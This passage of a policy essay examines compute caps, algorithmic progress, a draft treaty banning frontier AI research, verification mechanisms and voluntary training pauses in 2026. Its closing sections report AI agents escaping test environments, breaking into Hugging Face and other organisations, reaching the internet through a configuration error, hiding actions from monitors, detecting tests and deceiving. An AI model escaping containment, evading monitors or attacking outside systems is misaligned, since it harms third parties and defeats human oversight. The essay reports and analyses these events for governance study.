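after three years. With sixfold improvement it will take 10²⁵ ÷ 6³, or about 4.6 × 10²².

A government might decide that clusters of up to eight H100s are too small to monitor. Eight H100s running at 40% of full speed perform about 10²³ operations in a year. The last column of the table shows how long it would be until a year of training on such a cluster could produce a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today, if chips got no better.

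| Yearly improvement in methods | Operations needed after three years | Time until eight H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 6.2 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²² | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.1 years |

Current estimates cover this whole range. Nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly, so researchers usually measure how much models have improved and subtract what the extra compute explains. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did this for hundreds of models and estimated roughly threefold progress a year, or 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. A later critic, Whitfill, thought the paper might have overstated the total about tenfold, because models with better methods also tended to be larger.

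Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The lowest figure in the table comes from a study that used experiments to reconstruct past progress. The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Most studies cover only the first and largest stage of training, but one estimate found that the later change to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. A range this wide gives very little guidance to a regulator deciding how often to lower a threshold.

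### Discoveries made on eight chips

Research on better methods needs chips too, so limiting chips might slow the progress that would otherwise undermine the limit. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) tested this by examining how much compute past discoveries had used. He chose Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 because their developers had published unusually full accounts of the training. He listed 36 innovations that went into the two models and their predecessors, found the paper that introduced each one, and added up the operations in its experiments. He also recorded the speed of the hardware, because some methods need many chips at once, but only briefly.

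"Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer in 2017, used one machine with eight chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training over many chips, took a negligible number of operations but needed hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. A quarter of the innovations took hardly any operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a whole model.

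Peter Barnett then found that even a strict hardware limit of eight H100s would have allowed about half of these innovations, and so would a cap on total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2. Barnett, whose institute wants to restrain AI, nevertheless concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls were unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

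The study could underestimate how much computing power research needs, because it counts only published experiments, and researchers may have run many more that failed. It also leaves out the later, larger tests that convinced companies to adopt a method, and everything OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept secret. It could also overestimate the need, because researchers with few chips would use them more carefully, run them for longer and look for methods that suit small machines. Finally, the study counts a minor adjustment and the transformer as one innovation each, so a limit that allows half of the innovations does not necessarily allow half of the progress.

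Small machines may soon not be enough for AI research. Among innovations that used significant compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the typical innovation of this kind in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might slow progress, and it would still be 10 to 100 times below the compute companies used to train leading models in 2025.

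### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave a better reason to think that caps could work. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models, removed one modern component at a time, and measured how much extra compute the model needed to do equally well. Most components saved less than half the compute. All the changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the total at small scale stayed below 100-fold.

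Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing progress in two changes that save more compute as models grow. The first was replacing LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, with transformers. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy performance target, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. When they extended the trend to the larger models of 2023, the gain reached 352-fold. The second was correcting the formula for dividing compute between model size and training data, which gave another 3.7-fold gain.

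Together with smaller improvements, these two changes produced a 3,360-fold gain, or about 2.1-fold a year. They account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold gain counts equally. Developers with little compute benefited much less. At 10¹⁶ operations, better methods gave perhaps a 20-fold gain, which is less than chips improved over a decade.

Gundlach and colleagues concluded that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress considerably. Companies might be unable to use the best new methods. Researchers might not even recognise these methods, because one that is very valuable at large scale can look ordinary in a small test.

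The transformer supports only the first half of that argument. Its inventors found it on eight chips, and by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate it was already about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale common in 2017, so its advantage was hard to miss. A cap set as high as eight H100s would also have left developers most of the 3,360-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that gain at 1.3 × 10²² operations, and eight H100s can perform several times as many in a year, about 10²³. The same cap would slow progress much more if the next important methods pay off only at 10²⁵ operations or above, and nobody knows whether they will.

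The figures also depend on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and leading models have thousands of times more, so a small error in the trend would greatly change the result. Ho and colleagues had earlier considered whether gains grow with scale and found the effect negligible. Neil Thompson co-wrote both papers.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts Gundlach and colleagues' finding but suggests another explanation for it. Economists usually write

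capability = quality of methods × training compute

An extreme alternative is that methods help only up to the amount of compute available. If methods score 100 and compute scores 10, the usual formula multiplies them to give a capability of 1,000. The alternative counts only 10 of the methods score, which gives 10 × 10, or 100. Better methods would then add nothing until compute increased, so a cap on compute would work very well.

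But researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their employers kept buying more chips. If a law stopped that growth, they would have a reason to look for methods that work best at small scale, as Chinese companies did to some extent. Past data can't show how much they would find, because nobody has yet stopped the growth everywhere.

### Can companies keep their models closed?

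A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Limits on chips therefore work much better before training than after a model has spread.

Keeping some models closed helps only until somebody releases an equally capable open one. In November 2024, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had matched the test scores of the best closed ones 5 to 22 months later. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it put the average delay at about three months. If that delay still held, anyone could download a model with a dangerous ability about three months after the ability first appeared in a closed model, unless the developers of open models withheld it.

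The three-month figure probably makes open models look a little too good, because developers can train them to do well on popular tests. The figure also predates the latest export rules. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, so a shortage of chips in China could lengthen the delay.

Thieves can also steal a company's model weights. A government could not be sure that a company had obeyed an order to delete a dangerous model, because training normally leaves many copies on different machines. Nobody has a reliable way to prove to a rival country that all the copies are gone.

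### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

*The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, asks what would prevent governments from restraining AI later, even if they all agreed that they should. Its author starts from a plan in which states ban training above a threshold, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that would undermine the threshold, and check each other's compliance. Peter Barnett then describes four ways in which the plan could become unworkable:

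- Chips could spread so widely that inspectors cannot find enough of them. Factories could also multiply, or companies could learn to deceive the monitors.
- The threshold could stop working, because better methods reduce the compute needed or let developers train one model across many small, unmonitored sites.
- Somebody could train or release a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments would then have to monitor everyone able to run it, including on small clusters. The danger includes models that can do AI research themselves.
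- Restraint could become politically impossible if economies depend on ever better AI, companies lobby successfully, or states refuse inspections.

Governments could reverse some of these problems more easily than others. A state that refuses inspections now can accept them later, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear weapons despite mistrusting each other. Finding chips that have already spread would be difficult. Peter Barnett considers it almost impossible to reverse algorithmic progress or the release of a dangerous model, because people cannot unlearn a method or take back a file they have shared.

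He admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early. He wants them to find existing chips, keep chip production concentrated, pay for better monitoring, make companies report what their models can do, and start talks between the United States and China. He also wants new chips to have location checks that cannot be switched off, a much stricter measure than asking customers to install software.

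The argument is convincing about which losses are permanent, but less so about how soon they will happen. Because the point of no return is hard to identify, it could be decades away or already past. The case for acting early therefore depends on whether the measures impose as little burden as he claims.

Most governments could find out where the chips are at little cost. One proposal would also limit small buyers' direct purchases, so they would have to rent from large cloud companies instead. These buyers would lose some independence and privacy, but a government could quickly cut off a dangerous user. The United States needed only one new rule to restrict what Chinese companies rent abroad, but it has no comparable way to recover the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have already taken into China.

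## Could a ban on AI research be enforced?

Governments could probably enforce a research ban against the big AI companies, which are few, well known and mostly law-abiding. They would be much less likely to find a small secret project, especially one that a state was hiding. Small projects matter because eight H100 chips would have been enough for about half of the published innovations that Peter Barnett examined. A limit on chips would therefore leave much research possible, and some campaigners want governments to ban the research as well.

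### The draft treaty

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. The halt would last until people could develop superintelligence safely, which might take decades. They admitted that the political will for this did not yet exist.

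The draft would ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, which is a tenth of the Sanders–Casar threshold and about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and could use only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

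A cluster of 16 H100s, small enough to escape monitoring, would need about five years at 40% of full speed to perform 10²⁴ operations, so it would be poorly suited to a forbidden training run. But it would pass 10²² operations, the point at which a developer has to report the run, in about 18 days, and inspectors would be unlikely to notice if the developer didn't report it.

### What Article VIII restricts

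The research ban is in Article VIII, which covers four kinds of work:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or greatly reduce the computing power it needs
- ways of training a model across many scattered sites, or of evading the limits on training
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

Chip research is on the list partly because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide. Research on a particular application, such as diagnosing disease, stays legal as long as it does not make AI more capable in general.

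The draft divides restricted research into controlled and prohibited work. Scientists could continue controlled research, but their governments would have to monitor it and open it to the treaty's reviewers. Governments would have to prevent prohibited research and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. In the United States, a rule against teaching or publishing such research would have to survive a challenge under the First Amendment.

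The treaty does not specify which topics are controlled and which are prohibited, but leaves that to a Research Controls division, to which every member state sends a representative. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the boundaries at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. If researchers found a dangerous shortcut that the existing rules did not cover, and the head banned it, either government could make it legal again after 30 days by withholding its approval.

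Reviewers would also have to distinguish general advances from applications before anyone knew where the research would lead. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. A reviewer at the time might reasonably have classed the paper as translation research, but the transformer became the basis of nearly all the systems that the treaty is meant to restrain.

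A broader version is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the same institute. Article VIII of that version restricts all research into forms of AI other than machine learning, even research with no obvious connection to superintelligence. It also covers new training methods for leading models that would only make them cheaper to run. The later draft is easier to defend because it restricts only research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or threaten verification, though officials would have to judge when research met that test.

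### Why ban algorithms as well as limiting chips?

Scher and colleagues called restricting research "normally a bad idea", but thought it necessary here because better methods would gradually make a limit on chips less effective. If methods improve threefold a year, as they assumed, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to a single H100 in about two and a half years to give the same protection, and eventually to the level of home computers. They doubted that governments could monitor home computers, and thought it would be wrong to try.

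At 2.1-fold a year, the lowest current estimate, the limit would still fall to one H100 in less than four years, so the argument holds for a wide range of average rates. It is weaker if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the most valuable methods help large training runs much more than small ones, because a ban on large runs would then remove much of the benefit of new methods without banning research.

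Scher and colleagues worry less about steady progress than about two other dangers. One is a sudden jump like the transformer, which cut the necessary computing power 7.2-fold, or about two years of ordinary progress, according to an estimate they cite. Inspectors might get no warning of another such invention. The other danger is that somebody could find an approach quite unlike today's machine learning that needs few chips. Limits on chips would not stop that, and a ban would also have trouble stopping it, because a handful of people with ordinary computers could do the work.

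*Why a research ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, concedes that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private. It predicts that a ban on publishing new ones would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and nearly all corporations, and leaves the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. The percentage is a guess, but a company could hardly raise billions of dollars for openly illegal work, and most researchers would rather change subjects than go to prison.

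### Who would carry on?

Aaron Scher, who helped draft the treaty, has since studied how governments could check that others were obeying the research ban. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers three kinds of violator. A state might run a secret, well-secured programme in its own hidden data centres. An established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek has great expertise, but inspectors know where it is and it generally obeys the law. Rogue academics and other small groups might carry on out of conviction, but with few resources they would probably make slow progress unless they found a completely new approach.

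Inspectors could start from a fairly short list of people. For the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in six companies' technical reports. They raised this to about 5,000 to allow for companies that publish no such lists. They thought that probably only hundreds of people were critical to the most advanced work. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure for the researchers who matter.

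The AI researchers on the list are few enough to interview, and perhaps to pay. From 1994 an international centre in Moscow gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills, and Scher and colleagues suggest similar incentives for AI researchers. But the list would go out of date during a halt of several decades. A state that wanted a secret programme could use papers that are already public to train young scientists unknown to inspectors.

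Scher also guesses that making the research a crime would cut worldwide effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the ban will be enforced. In the example of 100 equally strong research groups, the average wait for a discovery would then be between five and 50 years, so a ban might delay it by a few years or by several decades. The delay also depends on who continues the research, because a well-funded state laboratory could make up most of the remaining effort and be far more productive than scattered amateurs.

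### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher lists 28 mechanisms in four groups. Five of them would make other countries more confident, though they are not verification in the usual sense. One example is having world leaders declare publicly that secret AI research is a serious offence.

| Target | Number | Example | Precedent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers | The US securities regulator has paid informants over $2 billion since 2010 | Somebody on the inside has to talk |
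| Declared organisations | 12 | Full-time auditors inside AI companies | American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since 1978 | Auditors must recognise a forbidden idea |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Automatic screening of what users ask models and how the models answer | AI companies already screen for some misuse | Users can disguise their work, and outsiders need proof that the screening covers every chip |
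| Spread of knowledge and models | 3 | Keeping training methods secret | The born-secret rule for nuclear weapons | A valuable method may be easy to remember and pass on |

Police and spies already use most of the established methods for enforcing a ban. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the best ways of finding covert projects, and governments could start on both immediately. They could also interview researchers, search premises and make company employees sign statements that no forbidden work is going on. The signed statements would be cheap, but they wouldn't stop a determined cheat, who would lie.

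Several of the more technical ideas do not work yet. Lie detectors are too unreliable to screen people, although American intelligence agencies use them. Nobody has a practical way to prove to an outsider which data a model was trained on. Chips could be required to run only approved models, but users have often broken the similar software locks that film and music companies put on their products. An AI system could check a company's code for forbidden research without showing trade secrets to inspectors, but somebody might trick it, and inspectors would need to know it had been given all the code.

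One of the most useful proposals is for inspectors to review the code for every large training run and allow only known methods. Research needs less computing power than large-scale training, so a secret team might discover a better training method on a few hidden chips. To build a very capable model with it, however, the team would probably want a large data centre, and inspectors would monitor almost all of those under the treaty. The code review would prevent the team from using its method in a monitored data centre, but not from discovering it, and would fail if the method worked well enough on the hidden chips.

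Governments would want to inspect a suspicious site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand such a "challenge inspection" at any facility, and the inspected country has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. The AI draft is weaker because a challenge inspection would need the consent of both the United States and China, so each could block one on its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious and might end the agreement, but it would leave the other government without proof. Each could still use spies and satellites, which the draft expressly allows.

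Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world. The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of employees for nearly 20 years, though under a treaty with no inspectors. An AI research project could need far fewer people.

### When AI systems do the research

A secret AI project now needs both chips and rare human experts. If AI systems could do the research themselves, it would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Inspectors would then learn much less from interviewing scientists and checking where they work, and with so few staff, the project would have few potential whistleblowers. A state could run as many copies of the model as its computers could handle. Some models might be small enough to run on consumer hardware.

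Automation would also help inspectors in some ways. Few people would object if an inspector recorded everything an AI system wrote, but they would object strongly if the inspector did this to a scientist. If AI systems on monitored chips did most of a company's research, automatic screening could check nearly all of it. Automation would therefore make declared companies easier to police, but it would also make covert projects harder to find. The overall effect is probably bad for enforcement, because declared companies were already easier to police than covert projects.

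The best time for a treaty would be before AI systems can do AI research. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to do research that would bring superintelligence much closer. By June 2026 Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. Governments would then have to monitor both the training of new models and the everyday use of existing ones, and everyday use takes far fewer chips and is harder to check.

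Governments could try to keep models from becoming good at AI research. Scher suggests, for example, that code should make up no more than 5% of a model's training data, and that the finished model should score below a set limit on tests of research ability. But nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Such limits also would not affect capable models that a state had already copied or stolen.

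### Surveillance, lost benefits and countries that refuse

Several of the 28 mechanisms would be very intrusive. Researchers might have to install monitoring software on their work computers, leave their phones outside secured rooms and answer questions from foreign officials. The draft treaty would allow their own government to supervise the interviews. That may protect a scientist in a democracy, but it offers little protection in a country whose government persecutes scholars. Scher accepts that officials could misuse the system for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

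Scher and colleagues reply that a race to superintelligence would be worse for freedom, because one to ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology in history. This answer will persuade readers who already expect superintelligence soon, but anyone who thinks it is distant or impossible would be accepting surveillance to prevent a dictatorship they don't expect. The treaty's penalties could also be harsh. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might extend the law on crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence.

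The treaty would also deprive the world of whatever better AI might have achieved. The draft reduces this loss by leaving today's models in use and making exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars. But a general-purpose model that was much better at science would be illegal for as long as the halt lasted. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify this loss. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents put it below 10%, though even a 2% or 3% chance would be very serious.

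Countries that refused to sign could continue their research. Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause without China would gain about six months, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before somebody else caught up. The coalition they propose would deny outsiders chips and the machines for making them, and then use sanctions. If those failed, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a project, a phrase broad enough to include sabotage or air strikes. Such attacks might work against a small country, but against a nuclear power they could start the kind of war that the treaty is partly meant to prevent.

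### When would two rivals both hold back?

Whether the United States and China would keep such an agreement depends largely on what each thinks it would gain by cheating. Suppose countries A and B have both promised to stop, and each can keep the promise or secretly continue. The payoffs below are hypothetical. Higher numbers are better, and B's payoffs mirror A's.

| What happens | Payoff to A if it mainly wants to win the race | Payoff to A if it mainly fears losing control of AI |
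|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 3 | 3 |
| A continues, B restrains itself | 5 | 2 |
| A restrains itself, B continues | 0 | 0 |
| Both continue | 1 | 1 |

If A mainly wants to win, it does better by continuing, whether or not B stops. A gets 5 instead of 3 if B stops, and 1 instead of 0 if B continues. B reasons the same way, so both continue and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to stop is not enough to solve it.

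If A mainly fears losing control of its own AI, it prefers to stop if B does too, because 3 is better than 2. Mutual restraint is then stable, because neither country gains by breaking it alone. But a race is also stable, because A would rather continue than be the only one to stop. With these numbers, A should stop only if it thinks the chance that B is cheating is below 50%. Two governments that both want to stop could therefore still race out of suspicion. Scher and colleagues expect hidden chips to cause such suspicion, since each government would assume that the other had some.

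Verification helps in both situations. Suppose A mainly wants to win, and B has a chance *q* of catching A in time to restart its own programme, which leaves both with 1. A's average payoff from cheating is

5 × (1 − *q*) + 1 × *q* = 5 − 4*q*

and this is less than 3, the payoff from keeping the promise, when *q* is above 50%. If B could also impose sanctions that reduced A's payoff to 0 when it was caught, a 40% chance of detection would be enough to break even. Where both governments mainly fear losing control, inspections work by reassuring each that the other has stopped.

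Inspectors don't have to be perfect, but they must discover cheating before the cheat has won. They could probably do this for large training runs in monitored data centres, but they might not catch a small research team with hidden chips in time. A treaty that limited only training would therefore be more stable than one that also depended on stopping every forbidden experiment. A government might also keep an agreement it would otherwise have broken if it became convinced that nobody could control superintelligence, because it would then value winning much less.

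### What the United States and China have agreed

Donald Trump appears to see AI development as a race. "Whoever wins SI wins," he told reporters on 20 November 2026, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). SI, for super intelligence, is his administration's name for AI. He had just returned from meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and announced that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He was open to reasonable regulation, but not if it would destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

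In September the two governments made AI part of their trade negotiations for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they agreed to a separate "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Berkowitz (2026) reported would meet by November in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected officials to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and to have a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

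Bessent also announced the main result of the Shenzhen meeting, an understanding that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this understanding. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi urged both countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This wording is compatible with the American version but much vaguer.

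None of these measures limits research or the training of larger models. The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods roughly match the first stage of the draft treaty's plan, which covers transparency and trust-building. The two sides also disagree about what should come next. China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, as its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), while Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA.

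The United States and China are still competing over AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, reports Bessent's insistence that American laboratories must keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. He also said the United States was tightening its limits on chips. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

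## Have AI developers held back their own research?

AI developers have sometimes delayed releasing a model because they thought it was dangerous. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their training. Both companies could stop at short notice, but the halts lasted days or weeks, other research continued, and each company decided for itself when to start again.

### GPT-2's staged release

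In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write realistic paragraphs of text. It published a paper on the method and a small version with 124 million parameters, but kept back the full version, with 1.5 billion, because it feared people would use the model to write fake news. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) notes that OpenAI also withheld the code and the training data. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

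In May OpenAI replaced its refusal with a "staged release", in which it would publish larger and larger versions and watch for misuse in between. VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model* reported that by August, when OpenAI released a version about half the full size, it had spoken with five organisations that had already reproduced GPT-2. That month two recent Brown University graduates put their own full-size copy online, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

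OpenAI released the full model in November anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* acknowledged that others had published larger models since August, and said that the company had kept to its release plan to give researchers a test case. The company had found no strong evidence of misuse, but there might have been little misuse even without the delay, so this does not show that the delay prevented any. The delay was short because OpenAI had published the method and copying the model was cheap. A leading model today would cost far more to copy, even for someone who knew exactly how its developer had trained it.

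In *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019), OpenAI said it hoped staged release, combined with sharing models among partners, would become a foundation of responsible publication. This approach didn't catch on in that form. In 2020 OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 over the internet and never released the parameters, which let it cut off abusive users and gave it a product. In 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but someone leaked the parameters within about a week.

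### Caution or commercial secrecy?

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, training data or training method, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the stronger reason at the time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, mainly to protect its competitive position.

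Counts of published papers also suggest that AI developers have held back research, but less clearly. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 and found that the share with an industry author had fallen notably since a peak between 2018 and 2021. The remaining industry papers documented their methods better than before. One possible explanation is that they are essentially academic work by people with academic backgrounds, while companies keep the commercially valuable results to themselves.

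*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the industry-funded share of AI papers fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. These figures end before the commercial boom that followed ChatGPT. Both studies also cover all kinds of companies, whose share can fall because universities publish more. The studies are therefore weak evidence about what the few leading laboratories now withhold.

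AI laboratories seem to keep their training methods secret mostly for commercial reasons. If they acted only from caution, they would hide dangerous results but publish harmless methods that make training cheaper, which a company acting only for profit would hide. Caution has sometimes led them to publish more. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, despite the commercial sensitivity. OpenAI thinks laboratories could use the measure to set shared safety thresholds.

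### A withdrawn pledge and a letter from employees

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped the promise in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy still requires additional safeguards as models become more capable. But the change shows that a company's promise is a weak restraint, because the company can withdraw it.

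The employees who asked the US government in July to help build the tools for a slowdown titled their letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They wanted the effort to be international, and wrote that society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece, 2026). AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a given country may build AI above a specified level of ability. The July letter asked governments to make a slowdown possible, whereas the 2023 open letter had asked the laboratories to stop at once.

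### The pauses of summer 2026

That July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The table lists the four largest halts that followed, all of them voluntary. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

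| Company | What stopped | How long | What ended it, or will |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Stronger barriers around its research systems and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | OpenAI first wanted evidence from smaller runs |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Repairs to weaknesses that its own agents had found |
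| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic's judgment that security has improved enough |

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI had first taken a narrower emergency measure, stopping its leading models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet inside its research clusters. Engineers then reviewed each piece of work to decide whether it could safely resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that safety research moved to the more secure systems first. Much of the work on Astra, its next major model, was still on hold in mid-August because the company thought the model might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks.

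OpenAI also wrote a rule for future halts. If automatic monitors report a likely breach of an important security barrier, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. These details show that a laboratory can sort its research by danger and stop only part of it. Legislators could require this by law, though officials would need far more access to the company than they have now.

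Anthropic had a similar problem when its models broke into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. The company said in August that it had stopped its external cyber tests and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Neither company stopped all its research. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI continued smaller training runs and moved some resources to safety.

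### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the whole industry to slow the improvement of its models. He feared that AI systems were beginning to speed up the building of their successors, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

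1. Each company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and that companies should take enough time to make their models safe.

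He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so he expected another year or two of studying them to greatly reduce the danger. This is a good argument about technical research, but the pause proposed in 2023 was also meant to give people time to write safety rules and set up audits, which they could have done with weaker models.

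Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the call, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The companies could still use those abilities themselves, including for further AI research. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

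Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The accusation has some basis, because Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China and stop its companies from copying American models.

### The September pause and the shelved model

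On 20 September, eight days after Amodei's essay, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped the training run and then paused its most capable models much more broadly than in August. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and cut training off from the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that no agent could easily escape without the monitors detecting it.

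OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The newspaper also reported that METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

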